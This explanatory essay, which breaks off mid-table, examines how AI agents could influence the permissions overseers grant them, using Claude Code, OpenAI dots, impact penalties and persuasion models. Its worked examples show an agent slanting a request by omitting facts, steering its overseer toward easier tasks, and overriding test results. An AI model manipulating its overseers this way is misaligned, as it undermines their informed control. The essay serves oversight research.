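# How AI agents can influence the approvals and exemptions their overseers grant

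## What do AI agents need permission for, and who grants it?

AI agents are software systems that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A person or an organisation usually decides what an agent may do on its own and what it must first get permission to do. The agent often supplies the information used to make those decisions, so it can influence them.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that pursue complex goals through independent action, with only limited human oversight. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions, an agent can delete a file, send an email or spend money. The paper opens with a case in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers, adjusted the stock and set prices, but it lost money, partly because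 employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic later added better oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

AI systems vary in how independent they are. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wrote when GPT-4 was current, rates a system by how difficult its goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it adapts to the unexpected and how far it can work without human intervention. The paper also names three parties around an agent. The model developer trains the underlying model, the system deployer builds a product on it and connects it to tools, and the user gives it a goal.

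Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The deployer could have required explicit approval for the purchase, the user could have declined to let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Any of these parties can be the overseer, meaning the person or body that decides what an agent may do. The applicant is whoever asks for permission, whether an AI agent asking its overseer or a firm asking a regulator.

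Authority over what an agent may do is often split. For dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, the user holds most of it. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what the agent does on its own, review its work and can pause it at any time. Workplaces add more layers. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change data need human approval by default, but whoever creates an agent can change that default, and workspace settings determine which apps and actions the agent can reach at all. The employee who approves an action may therefore have had no say in which actions need approval.

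### Four decisions

An approval is permission for one plan or one action. An exemption is a decision not to apply a rule or penalty to a given applicant, effect or kind of action. Overseers grant both, and they also decide what the agent works on. Two products that worked this way in late 2026 were dots and Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and it reads and changes files and runs commands on the user's machine.

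**Approving a plan.** The overseer decides on a whole proposed course of action before work starts. Claude Code has a plan mode for this. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user agrees. A user who approves the plan also chooses how closely the work that follows will be checked. They can let the agent carry on in auto mode, in which a second model checks actions instead of the user, or they can review each edit by hand. The user can also send the plan back for more planning, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it.

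**Answering a permission prompt.** A permission prompt is a request, shown during work, to allow the agent's next action. Claude Code's Manual mode produces many of them because the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot, one of OpenAI's agents, noticed that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar and suggested two delivery options with prices. After the user picked one, the dot showed the order details and waited for approval before placing the order. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through Wallet, a payment feature in ChatGPT, also need the user's approval. Users of dots can write Custom Rules that require approval for particular actions or block them, and the user must always do certain tasks,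 such as changing a password. OpenAI's help page for another of its products, *ChatGPT agent*, lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites.

A standing exemption lets an agent take a class of actions without asking each time. In Claude Code, it is often an allow rule, which might be as narrow as one test command or as broad as every shell command. When a session enters auto mode, the software drops broad rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code and keeps the narrow ones.

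ChatGPT offers approvals and exemptions in a single menu. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the choices: deny the action, allow it once, allow it and future low-risk actions on the same account, or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. Allowing an action once is an approval, while the last two choices are exemptions because the user no longer sees each covered action before it runs. OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. Similarly, in some modes, Claude Code's prompt for a single shell command includes the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Each exemption enlarges the agent's permission set, all the options it may choose from without asking again.

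An overseer can exempt effects as well as actions. Impact penalties lower an agent's score for changing the world, and a whitelisted consequence is a change that the operator has declared acceptable, so the agent is not penalized for it. Claude Code has no such score, but it has a similar setting. An administrator can list trusted storage buckets and services, and the reviewing model then allows the agent to send data to them. The listing does not cover destructive operations on the same infrastructure.

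**Choosing the next task.** With a coding agent, the user typically types the next instruction, although auto mode nudges Claude Code to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. OpenAI's dots propose tasks themselves. In an example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier now sells for $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. According to Keverenge, OpenAI restricts unprompted background research to read-only tools, so the dot can gather information but not act on it. Even with that limit, the dot chooses which tasks to raise for approval, and the user may never hear about the ones it passed over.

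### Automated reviewers

People get tired of approval prompts and turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default settings required approval for every file write and shell command. Developers couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some bypassed the checks altogether. Anthropic responded by having an AI model approve or block the agent's actions in place of a person. In recent versions of Claude Code, most interactive sessions start in auto mode.

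OpenAI did much the same for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that sessions with the automatic reviewer stop for a human about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex needs no permission. The other 720 crossed its boundary and went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Dots also go through a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

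Human overseers keep a role under these arrangements, but a smaller one. The model that reviews Claude Code's actions blocks many kinds of action by default, including production deployments, changes to access rights and mass deletion on cloud storage. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval where it can. Anthropic warned at launch that the reviewer may still allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear or when it has too little information about the user's systems.

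### A running example: the old backups

An invented case illustrates the four decisions. An infrastructure manager instructs an agent to cut the company's cloud storage costs without deleting anything. The agent can read the bill, the stored files and the access logs. It compresses old logs and moves rarely opened files to cheaper storage, which reduces the monthly bill from $10,000 to $8,000. The largest remaining item is $3,000 a month for backups more than a year old. The agent asks for an exemption to delete them.

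| Decision | What the manager has to answer | What a yes permits |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Compress the logs and move rarely opened files? | The steps in that plan |
| Permission prompt | Delete this one backup from March 2024? | One deletion |
| Exemption | Stop applying "delete nothing" to backups over a year old? | Every such deletion, now and later |
| Next task | Look at backups next, or at duplicate images? | Further work on the chosen item |

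The exemption is by far the largest of these. More backups turn a year old every month, so the manager would be giving up files that the company has not made yet.

Claude Code's auto mode has mass deletion on cloud storage on its default block list, and its reviewer also treats a limit that the user states in conversation as a reason to block. According to Anthropic, such a limit holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent judges that a condition for lifting it has been met. To permit a blocked action, the user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the permission covers one action unless the user grants it as standing. Some blocks remain whatever the user writes. Because a long session can lose the message that stated a limit, Anthropic recommends that anyone who wants a hard guarantee use a deny rule, which blocks matching actions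 in every mode.

These rules determine who may lift the restriction, but they don't help the manager judge whether lifting it is wise. The manager relies mostly on what the agent reports to decide that.

### Informing the overseer and undue influence

A request is meant to inform the overseer. Suppose an agent asks a manager for permission to delete several hundred backups that only the agent has reviewed. For the request to be useful, the agent should tell the manager what the backups contain, whether newer copies hold the same data, whether any law or contract requires the company to keep them, and that the deletion would be permanent. If the manager agrees after reading this, the agent has influenced the decision as it should.

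Influence is undue when it raises the chance of approval without improving the overseer's understanding of the proposal. Suppose that two of the backups hold the only surviving accounts of a closed office. A request to "remove stale backups and save $3,000 a month" contains nothing false, but it makes approval more likely by leaving out the fact most likely to make the manager refuse. A request that argued strongly for deletion but mentioned the accounts would leave the manager better informed. Undue influence can be hard to identify because every summary omits something, and managers would soon stop reading if every request came with a full inventory.

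Most of this influence comes from information asymmetry, framing and agenda control. Information asymmetry means that the applicant knows things about a proposal that the overseer does not, as with the closed office's accounts. Framing means presenting the same facts in a way that changes the decision. For example, "stale backups" and "our only records from before last year" could describe the same files. Agenda control is the power to choose which options the overseer sees, in what order and in what groups. A manager might find the backups bundled with fifty harmless clean-up steps, or never learn that the company could keep the backups in cheaper storage.

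None of these channels requires an agent that intends to mislead. Shavit and colleagues distinguish a system's capacity to pursue goals from consciousness and self-motivation, and an agent can influence approvals without either. Suppose a developer trains the storage agent by rewarding the savings it achieves. Over thousands of practice runs, requests worded in certain ways are approved more often. Those runs save more money, so training strengthens whatever in the agent produced the wording. Selection can have the same effect without training. If a company tries five agents and keeps the one that had the fewest requests refused, it may have picked the agent with the best proposals or the one whose requests left the most out, and it can't tell which from the number of refusals.

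## Why might an agent gain by shaping what its overseer allows?

An agent gains by influencing its overseer when the overseer's decision affects the agent's score and the agent's behavior affects that decision. This doesn't require the agent to dislike oversight or want power. It is easiest to see in an agent with an impact penalty, because the penalty gives a permission a numerical value.

### A score with a penalty for impact

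An AI whose goal is to filter spam could, in principle, succeed by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a way to keep a powerful AI safe even when its goal was as crude as this. Adding prohibitions to the goal is the usual remedy, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. They proposed to limit the AI's effect on the world in general, with the objective

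U = u − μR

U is the total that the AI tries to maximize. u measures success at the task, such as the amount of spam caught. R measures the AI's impact, or how much it changes the world, and μ (mu) sets how heavily impact counts against success. If μ is 3, a plan with a u of 10 and an R of 3 has a U of 10 − (3 × 3) = 1. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u at a level the AI can approach without much difficulty and leave R uncapped, so that a huge success can't offset a huge impact.

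R compares the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. One version describes the world through millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compares how likely each combination of values is with the AI on and with it off. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without affecting some of these variables.

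Choosing μ is difficult. With a very large μ the AI does nothing, because almost any useful act changes something. The designers could start there and lower μ until the AI begins to work, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe, because a million small reductions might produce no action and the next one might produce dangerous behavior. There may even be no useful setting in between, because news that the AI has acted might itself affect economic policy or the development of AI, which also counts as impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the AI may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't, so the designers could leave the safe range without noticing.

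Attainable utility preservation, a later method, penalizes an agent for actions that substantially change how well it could pursue other objectives. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method and replaces the penalty's fixed weight with one that adjusts as the system runs.

### Letting the wanted effects through

Designers who penalize an AI for its impact on the world have to exempt the effects they want. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that cures cancer under such a penalty. A lower death rate counts as an impact, so the AI might kill enough people to bring the rate back to where it was.

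Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest exemption covers the content of a message. Suppose the AI's job is to send a message, O. The designers add a device that sends a random message if the AI is off, so O could be sent whether the AI is on or off. They then define the penalty, R, by comparing two worlds in which people received the same O, one with the AI on and one with it off. The effects of the message's content occur in both worlds, so the AI is penalized only for anything else it does. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this blocks the AI's other routes to influence but leaves all the risk in the message, which "can still be very dangerous".

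Their other method depends on an announcement. Suppose some people want stock market advice from the AI and will announce that "the AI's advice was good" if their fortune has grown tenfold a year later. R now compares worlds in which they make this announcement, with and without the AI, so the AI is not penalized for making them rich. The method works only if they could also have succeeded by luck. In one example, the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and the announcement follows only if that stock beats all the others. A random pick would do this one time in a thousand, and the AI raises those odds.

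In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein warn against giving an AI the goal of having its clients announce that its advice was good. That announcement, A, is a reasonable sign of success in a world without the AI, where nothing is working to produce it. But telling the AI to "ensure A happens" would be very dangerous, because A is only loosely connected with what people want. The AI could make its clients rich, or it could find some other way to get them to say the advice was good. An overseer's approval has the same weakness when used as a goal, since a manager can approve a bad plan.

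### A list of permitted changes

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed whitelisting a few kinds of change and penalizing all others. The agent treats the world as a set of objects and assigns probabilities to what each object is. If it knocks over a vase, its belief shifts from "vase" to "shards", and it is penalized in proportion to the shift unless that change is on the whitelist. Each entry covers change in one direction only, so an agent that is allowed to mend a vase is still penalized for breaking one unless the list also allows that.

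Turner tested an agent with a whitelist in 100 small simulated worlds where agents earned rewards only for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the whitelist finished every world without causing a side effect.

A short list of allowed changes makes the agent cautious, so the agent will miss good opportunities. Turner suggested that an agent whose plans were held up by one forbidden change could ask a person to add that change to the list. Turner added that, to avoid manipulation, the agent should be indifferent to whether the person agrees.

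Whitelisting drew several objections, some of them from Turner. It tracks changes to objects but not to information, so it wouldn't penalize an agent for passing a strong magnet over a hard drive. This gap would be serious for the storage agent in the running example, because a disk looks the same after someone erases the backups on it. Other researchers asked how an agent should extend the list to new cases. An agent allowed to repaint red tiles blue can presumably repaint blue tiles red, but an agent allowed to turn a traffic light from red to green shouldn't assume it may do the reverse. They also doubted that anyone could list all the important consequences of success in advance.

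Exempting everything that follows from a finished task would avoid the need for a complete list of exemptions, but according to Arbital, it would allow too much. If the task is to paint every car pink, the exemption would rightly let people notice their pink cars, but it would also cover paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Telling the two apart seems to require judging which effects are good, which the impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

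The agent could also predict which changes a person would call problematic, and avoid or flag them. In a discussion of *Low impact* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that learning to predict such judgments looked more promising than defining impact by hand. Another replied that people can check only a limited number of changes. Ten checkers who each make four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day get through 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophic change that the agent ranked 1,000th.

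Turner's follow-up post, *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, addresses another objection, "clinginess". An agent penalized for every unlisted change, whoever makes it, has an incentive to stop other people from changing things. Turner's revised penalty covers the agent's own effects but not what people decide to do in response, so the agent can avoid the penalty by getting a person to cause the effect. Under this rule, the storage agent wouldn't need an exemption, because it could recommend deleting the backups and let the manager delete them.

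### What an exemption is worth

Suppose the storage agent maximizes U and has two plans. Plan A compresses the logs and moves rarely opened files. It scores 6 and has no penalty. Plan B also deletes the old backups. It would score 10, but the deletion has an R of 3 and μ is 3, so the penalty is 9 and the total is 1. Without an exemption, the agent follows Plan A. If the manager exempts the deletion, the penalty disappears and Plan B scores 10, so the agent gains 4 points from the exemption.

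The agent can ask the manager before it chooses and fall back on Plan A if the manager refuses. If p is the probability that the manager agrees, the agent's expected score is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. The agent can slant its request by leaving out the closed office's only surviving accounts, which a neutral request would mention.

| What the agent does | Chance of an exemption | Expected score |
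|---|---|---|
| Makes no request | 0 | 6.0 |
| Makes the neutral request | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Makes the slanted request | 0.7 | 8.8 |

The slanted wording gains the agent 2 points, although the backups are the same in both cases. The agent's score doesn't depend on whether the manager was right to agree. Once the manager grants the exemption, losing the accounts no longer lowers the agent's score, because the penalty was the only part of U that depended on that loss.

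A stricter penalty doesn't weaken this incentive. If μ were 30, Plan B would score −80 without an exemption, but the agent wouldn't have followed Plan B without one anyway, so the exemption would still be worth 4 points. A very light penalty does reduce the exemption's value. With a penalty of 1, Plan B scores 9 without an exemption, so getting one adds only 1 point. But the agent would then delete the backups without permission, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent that also makes permission worth seeking.

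Arbital lists this problem under "programmer manipulation". If programmers can whitelist consequences, the designers would somehow have to build an agent that doesn't prefer that they whitelist them. The agent would also have to avoid seeking out consequences that it expects the programmers to whitelist by mistake. This second requirement applies even if the agent doesn't try to persuade anyone. For example, if the storage agent learned that the manager never reads requests about backups, it could look for savings among the backups.

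An agent can have this incentive even without an impact penalty. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers any agent whose overseers can stop it or change its goal. The agent would expect to achieve X* if they never intervened, but the chance that they will lowers this to X* − d. Other things equal, d grows as the overseers become more willing to intervene. The agent can respond by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing the overseers or removing them. Which response is best for the agent depends on what it must give up for each.

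Clark argues that giving an agent the goal of promoting human welfare doesn't necessarily remove its incentive to influence its overseers. Such a goal rules out destroying humanity, but the agent may still be better off if it can manage the few people who can override it. This depends on how the goal defines welfare. If the definition counts oversight by people the agent has captured as a loss for everyone else, the goal gives the agent a reason not to capture them.

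### When the incentive disappears

Now suppose that influencing the manager carries its own penalty, and that the penalty for slanting the request is c. The slanted request then yields 8.8 − c and the neutral one 6.8, so the agent does better with the neutral request whenever c is more than 2. A commenter on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* suggested that an agent penalized for people's reactions might avoid unduly influencing them rather than hold everyone in place, since holding them in place would also be a large effect.

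A penalty for changing the manager's mind would also apply to honest requests. The neutral request gains the agent 0.8 points, so any penalty above 0.8 would stop it from asking at all. The penalty therefore has to apply to the slant in a request but not to the information. Turner asked how anyone could draw such a line without a value judgment, and compared an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase with an agent that does something after which the person decides to break it. After working on the problem, Turner was more pessimistic about finding a concise answer.

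A list that the manager fixes beforehand also removes the reason to slant a request, because the wording can't change whether a deletion is on the list. The drawback is that the agent can't get permission for a harmless deletion that isn't on the list. The manager also has to write the list without relying on the agent. If the manager drew it up from an inventory that the agent prepared, the agent could have influenced the list through the inventory. The agent can also still take advantage of a mistaken entry.

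The argument also assumes that the agent considers how its actions will affect the overseer's decision when it plans. If it fills in a standard form without considering how the wording affects the answer, slanted wording may still raise its score, but it won't choose the wording for that reason. One way to try to prevent such planning is to build agents that don't look far ahead.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined how far ahead a system has to plan before influencing someone becomes worthwhile. They define an objective as creating an incentive to influence a person if every best strategy makes that person's judgments develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer,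 and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple settings where the influence is permanent, influence is the best strategy for any system that plans far enough ahead, provided the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the influence than it could be without it.

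A standing exemption benefits the agent in a similar way, because the agent makes one request and keeps saving money as more backups turn a year old. An agent that counted only this week's savings would have less reason to slant that request.

However, looking less far ahead doesn't remove every incentive. Carroll and colleagues also describe clickbait, which gets a high rating now but loses the user's trust later. A system that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not. The storage agent could face the same choice if the manager always found out about a slanted request afterwards and refused everything from then on. The agent would gain 2 points now and lose 0.8 on each later request that it could have made neutrally. With three such requests still to come, it would lose 2.4 points in total, so it would do better not to slant the request. If the manager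 rarely finds out, slanting is still worthwhile for the agent.

Even an agent that doesn't plan can pick up slanted wording from training, and experiments are needed to find out what trained models do. Clark cites Turner's later argument that reward is not what trained systems optimize, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting a real model's behavior from a formula like U.

Clark names a further exception, an agent that expects its overseers to correct its mistakes. If the storage agent cared about more than the bill and thought the manager might know why the backups matter, a refusal would be useful to it, so it would have a reason to describe the backups fully. The sum above leaves this out because every refusal counts as a loss in U. Researchers have tried to design objectives without this property.

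### Getting easier tasks

An agent can also gain by influencing which task it is given next. Suppose a developer scores the storage agent on the share of tasks it completes, and the manager has to choose between a review of the backups, which are the company's largest remaining storage cost, and a clean-up of duplicate images. The agent would complete the review half of the time and the clean-up nine times in ten. If it describes both fairly, the manager chooses the clean-up with probability 0.3, and the agent's chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If it plays up the duplicates and calls the review premature, that probability rises to 0.8 and the agent's chance of success rises to 0.82. The agent is no better at either task, and the backups probably go unreviewed.

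Some steering of this kind is helpful, since a manager would want to know that a task will probably fail and that a more promising one is available. But the agent can raise its score with an exaggerated warning as well as an accurate one. An impact penalty gives it another reason to steer. Arbital notes that an agent planning across several rounds may try to get its programmers to choose plans with less impact.

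AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in the Arbital article *User manipulation* that an instruction-following AI will by default predict more success when its instructions are easier to carry out. A related Arbital entry, *User maximization*, gives the general principle that if the quantity an AI optimizes includes a user's reaction, its designers have told it to optimize the user.

The entry's example is an AI that maximizes the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a constant, such as a request to review the backups, the AI can raise the probability only by doing the review better. If the instructions are a variable, the formula covers whatever the user ends up asking for, so the AI can also raise the probability by getting the user to ask for something easier. Similarly, in the exemption example, p in the formula 6 + 4p is the manager's reaction,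 so the agent can raise its score by raising p.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, designed an agent that cares about later tasks but can't affect which ones come. They wanted to discourage side effects without having to list them. Their idea was that a side effect matters because it may get in the way of something people want done later. An agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box can't put flowers in the vase afterwards. The agent therefore earns a bonus for leaving future tasks possible. When it finishes its current task, the bonus is

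β × the sum over all tasks i of F(i) × V(i)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, V(i) is how well the agent could do that task from the state in which it has left the world, and β sets how much the future counts. Each task is to reach a particular state of the world, and V(i) falls as the number of steps needed rises. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a V of about 0.90, and a state the agent can no longer reach has a V of 0.

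Krakovna and colleagues give every possible state the same probability in F, and the agent's actions don't change those probabilities. Its actions affect only V, so it gains by keeping tasks achievable but not by steering the choice towards an easy one. The tasks are also hypothetical, so there is no person whose choice the agent could sway.

The bonus created a different problem. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. The agent took the dish off the belt because no future task could involve it once it was eaten. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by comparing the agent with one that does nothing, so the agent no longer gains by keeping a task possible if it would have become impossible anyway. With this change, the exact version of their method left the sushi alone and avoided side effects in every other world where they could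 run it. A neural-network approximation interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per episode, down from 0.64, but it still caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest world.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning F from human feedback in future work, which would bring the tasks closer to what people want. F would still be fixed if the designers learned it once, before the agent started. But if they kept updating F while the agent worked, the agent could affect the feedback and therefore the tasks it prepares for. An agent that suggests its own next tasks, as OpenAI's dots do, already affects which tasks it gets.

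## What happens when the applicant knows more than the person deciding?

The storage agent in the running example raised its chance of an exemption from 0.2 to 0.7 by slanting its request. This can work even on a manager who knows that the agent benefits from approval. In economists' models, overseers who account for what the applicant stands to gain and reason without error still approve many bad proposals when the applicant controls the information.

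### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Top executives may have the right to reject a division's project but still approve whatever the division proposes. Aghion and Tirole attribute this to the division knowing more about the project.

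In their model, a principal (the overseer) and a subordinate (the applicant) can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each party. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder. A principal who has learned the values picks the best project, worth B. If only the subordinate has learned them, it proposes its own favorite, which is worth αB to the principal on average. The number α is higher the more closely their interests coincide. The principal accepts the proposal because it is worth something, whereas doing nothing is worth zero and choosing blindly risks disaster. Before the cost of any effort, the principal can expect

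EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the manager of the storage agent looks into one proposal in five (E = 0.2), the agent learns the values nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and α is 0.6. The manager could overrule any proposal but has real authority in only 20% of cases. The agent makes the choice in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough, so nothing happens. The manager receives 0.632B on average instead of B.

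A subordinate gains more real authority when the principal is overloaded or the decision is urgent. A principal with many subordinates has less time for each proposal, so E falls. When a decision is urgent, the principal checks briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a subordinate whose favorite project would disappoint the principal might submit it late to leave less time for checking, although the lateness could arouse suspicion.

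A superior can gain by checking subordinates less, even though this means losing some control, because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. That argument concerns people, who find effort burdensome. A company can instruct a storage agent to read every access log, so it has less reason to relax its checks to encourage effort.

The need for approval can also give a subordinate a reason to withhold information. Suppose it knows something that would make the principal's own investigation easier. If the principal learns the projects' values and chooses, the subordinate gets a fraction β of what its favorite project would have given it. If the principal learns nothing, the subordinate gets its favorite with probability e. It therefore shares the information only if β is greater than e, so it says nothing when e is 0.9 and β is 0.5. In the same model,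 a subordinate with the formal right to decide never loses by sharing, because the principal can't use the information to overrule it.

In the basic model, the principal accepts proposals blindly only because the subordinate's preferred project is never harmful. Aghion and Tirole note that if the subordinate might propose a harmful project, and the principal can verify its evidence, the principal can withhold approval until the evidence rules that project out. The storage manager could likewise demand evidence that a deletion is safe, but the agent may decide how that evidence is produced.

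### A test designed to win approval

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether someone can change a perfectly rational person's decision by choosing what evidence to gather. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge. The numbers in that example also fit the old backups.

Suppose 30 of every 100 batches of backups are safe to delete, and the manager knows this but can't tell which ones. The manager considers a wrong deletion and a wrong refusal equally bad, so approves a deletion if its chance of being safe is at least 0.5. The agent gains from every approval, whether or not the deletion is safe. With no further evidence, the chance is 0.3, so the manager refuses every request.

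The agent now proposes a test, and the manager knows exactly how it works. The test might check whether newer backups contain files with the same names, without comparing the contents. Suppose that, of 100 batches, all 30 safe ones pass and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A batch that passes has a 0.5 chance of being safe, so the manager approves it. The manager refuses the 40 that fail, all of which are unsafe.

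| Test | Approvals per 100 requests | Unsafe approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Test that suits the agent best | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The approval rate rises from 0 to 60%, and half of the approvals are unsafe. The agent has reported every result truthfully, and the manager knows that it chose the test to win approvals. The manager still approves requests that pass the test because refusing them would be wrong as often as approving them.

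The manager learns from the test that a failed batch is certainly unsafe, but would have refused that batch anyway. The manager's decisions are correct 70 times in 100 with or without the test, so only the agent benefits from the information.

No test can win the agent more approvals if the manager reasons correctly. A result can raise or lower the manager's estimate of the probability that a batch is safe, but the estimates must average 0.3, the share of batches that are safe. If the manager approves a share x of requests, each with an estimate of at least 0.5, then 0.5x can't exceed 0.3, so x can't exceed 0.6. The limit is lower for a more demanding manager. Someone who regards a permanent loss as nine times worse than a wasted storage bill would approve only at an estimate of 0.9 or more, and the agent could then win at most 33 approvals in 100, about three of them unsafe.

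The ceiling doesn't protect a manager who believes every report. If the agent called every batch safe, the manager would approve all 100 requests, including the 70 unsafe ones.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this kind of model to an AI that advises a person on many yes-or-no facts at once. The person tries to guess as many facts correctly as possible, while the AI tries to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the facts are independent, the AI's best strategy leaves the person with no more correct guesses, on average, than they would have made without advice.

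The person can do better when the facts are related, because what the AI reveals about one fact also carries information about others. In one example with six related facts, the person's expected score is 39/31 of the score without advice, a gain of about 26%. But Yachbes and Tardos prove that advice from an AI pursuing its own objective can close at most half of the gap between the person's score without it and a perfect score. A manager who would judge 7 of 10 batches correctly unaided could reach 8.5 at most, and isn't guaranteed to gain anything.

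### When the agent can't commit to a test

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the agent can't distort or conceal a result once it has one. They consider this realistic where the law requires disclosure or where researchers must register a trial before it starts. In a talk on experiments with such models, Frechette (2017) sorted them by whether the sender can commit in advance to a rule for what it will report, and by whether the receiver can verify the message.

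If the agent can do neither, its messages are what economists call cheap talk. An agent that gains from every approval would describe every batch as safe, so a rational manager would learn nothing from its messages and would refuse every request, as if the agent had sent none.

Suppose instead that the agent can't commit to a test but can prove to the manager that a batch is safe when it is. The agent will show this proof whenever it has it. If the manager knows that the agent has examined every batch, the manager can conclude that any batch without proof is unsafe, and so approves only the 30 safe batches. The manager can't draw that conclusion if the agent might not have examined every batch, because the agent could lack proof for a batch it never examined or be hiding that the batch is unsafe.

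The agent therefore gets no approvals with cheap talk, 30 with proof that it may withhold, and 60 with a test that it commits to in advance. Binding the agent to report honestly helps it here because the manager can rely on a pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the agent never gains more from any of the alternative forms of communication than from commitment. They also show that the agent can keep the full advantage even if it may hide results, as long as the manager knows which test it ran and can verify what it reports. An agent that secretly ran ten checks and reported only one would not meet that condition.

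*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the case in between. In its example, a central bank publishes a report that a government wants to use to encourage investment. With some probability the bank follows its announced method, and otherwise the government chooses the report's contents. Investors can't tell which has happened.

In the backup example, the same arrangement changes little at first. Suppose the manager knows that the agent overrides one test result in five and always reports a pass when it does. The agent can compensate by announcing a stricter test that passes only 2 in 7 unsafe batches. Of 100 batches, the 80 honest reports contain 24 safe passes and 16 unsafe ones, and the 20 overridden reports add 6 safe and 14 unsafe. That again makes 60 passes, half of them unsafe. The agent can keep compensating until it overrides three results in seven, at which point the announced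 test has to be perfect. If it overrides any more, a pass no longer raises the manager's probability that a batch is safe to 0.5, and approvals fall from 60% to zero. Some tampering can therefore leave the approval rate unchanged, even when the manager knows exactly how common it is.

### Paying for the evidence

So far the agent's tests have been free, but *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that pays for research as it goes, such as a drug company running clinical trials. The applicant and the evaluator both see the results as they arrive, so they always agree on the probability that the proposal is good. The applicant gains from any approval, but the evaluator gains from approving a good proposal and loses from approving a bad one. Research continues until the probability that the proposal is good rises to the level needed for approval or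 falls so low that the applicant gives up.

A higher standard for approval makes the applicant give up sooner, because approval takes more research to reach. Suppose the storage agent researches 300 deletions, of which 90 are safe. If the manager approves a deletion once its probability of being safe reaches 0.5 and the agent gives up when it falls to 0.1, half of the requests succeed, because the starting probability of 0.3 is midway between the two. The manager approves 150 deletions, 75 of them unsafe, and the agent abandons 15 safe ones. If the manager instead requires 0.8 and the agent gives up at 0.2, the manager approves only 50 deletions, 10 of them unsafe, but the agent abandons 50 of the 90 safe ones.

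Henry and Ottaviani compare three procedures. In what they call informer authority, the applicant makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. The evaluator still decides, but can't ask for more research. In the other two procedures, the evaluator can hold out for more evidence, either by deciding as the results come in or by announcing a fixed standard at the start.

| Procedure | Evidence needed for approval | When the applicant gives up |
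|---|---|---|
| Single request | Just enough to make approval worthwhile for the evaluator | Latest |
| Fixed standard announced in advance | Between the other two | Between the other two |
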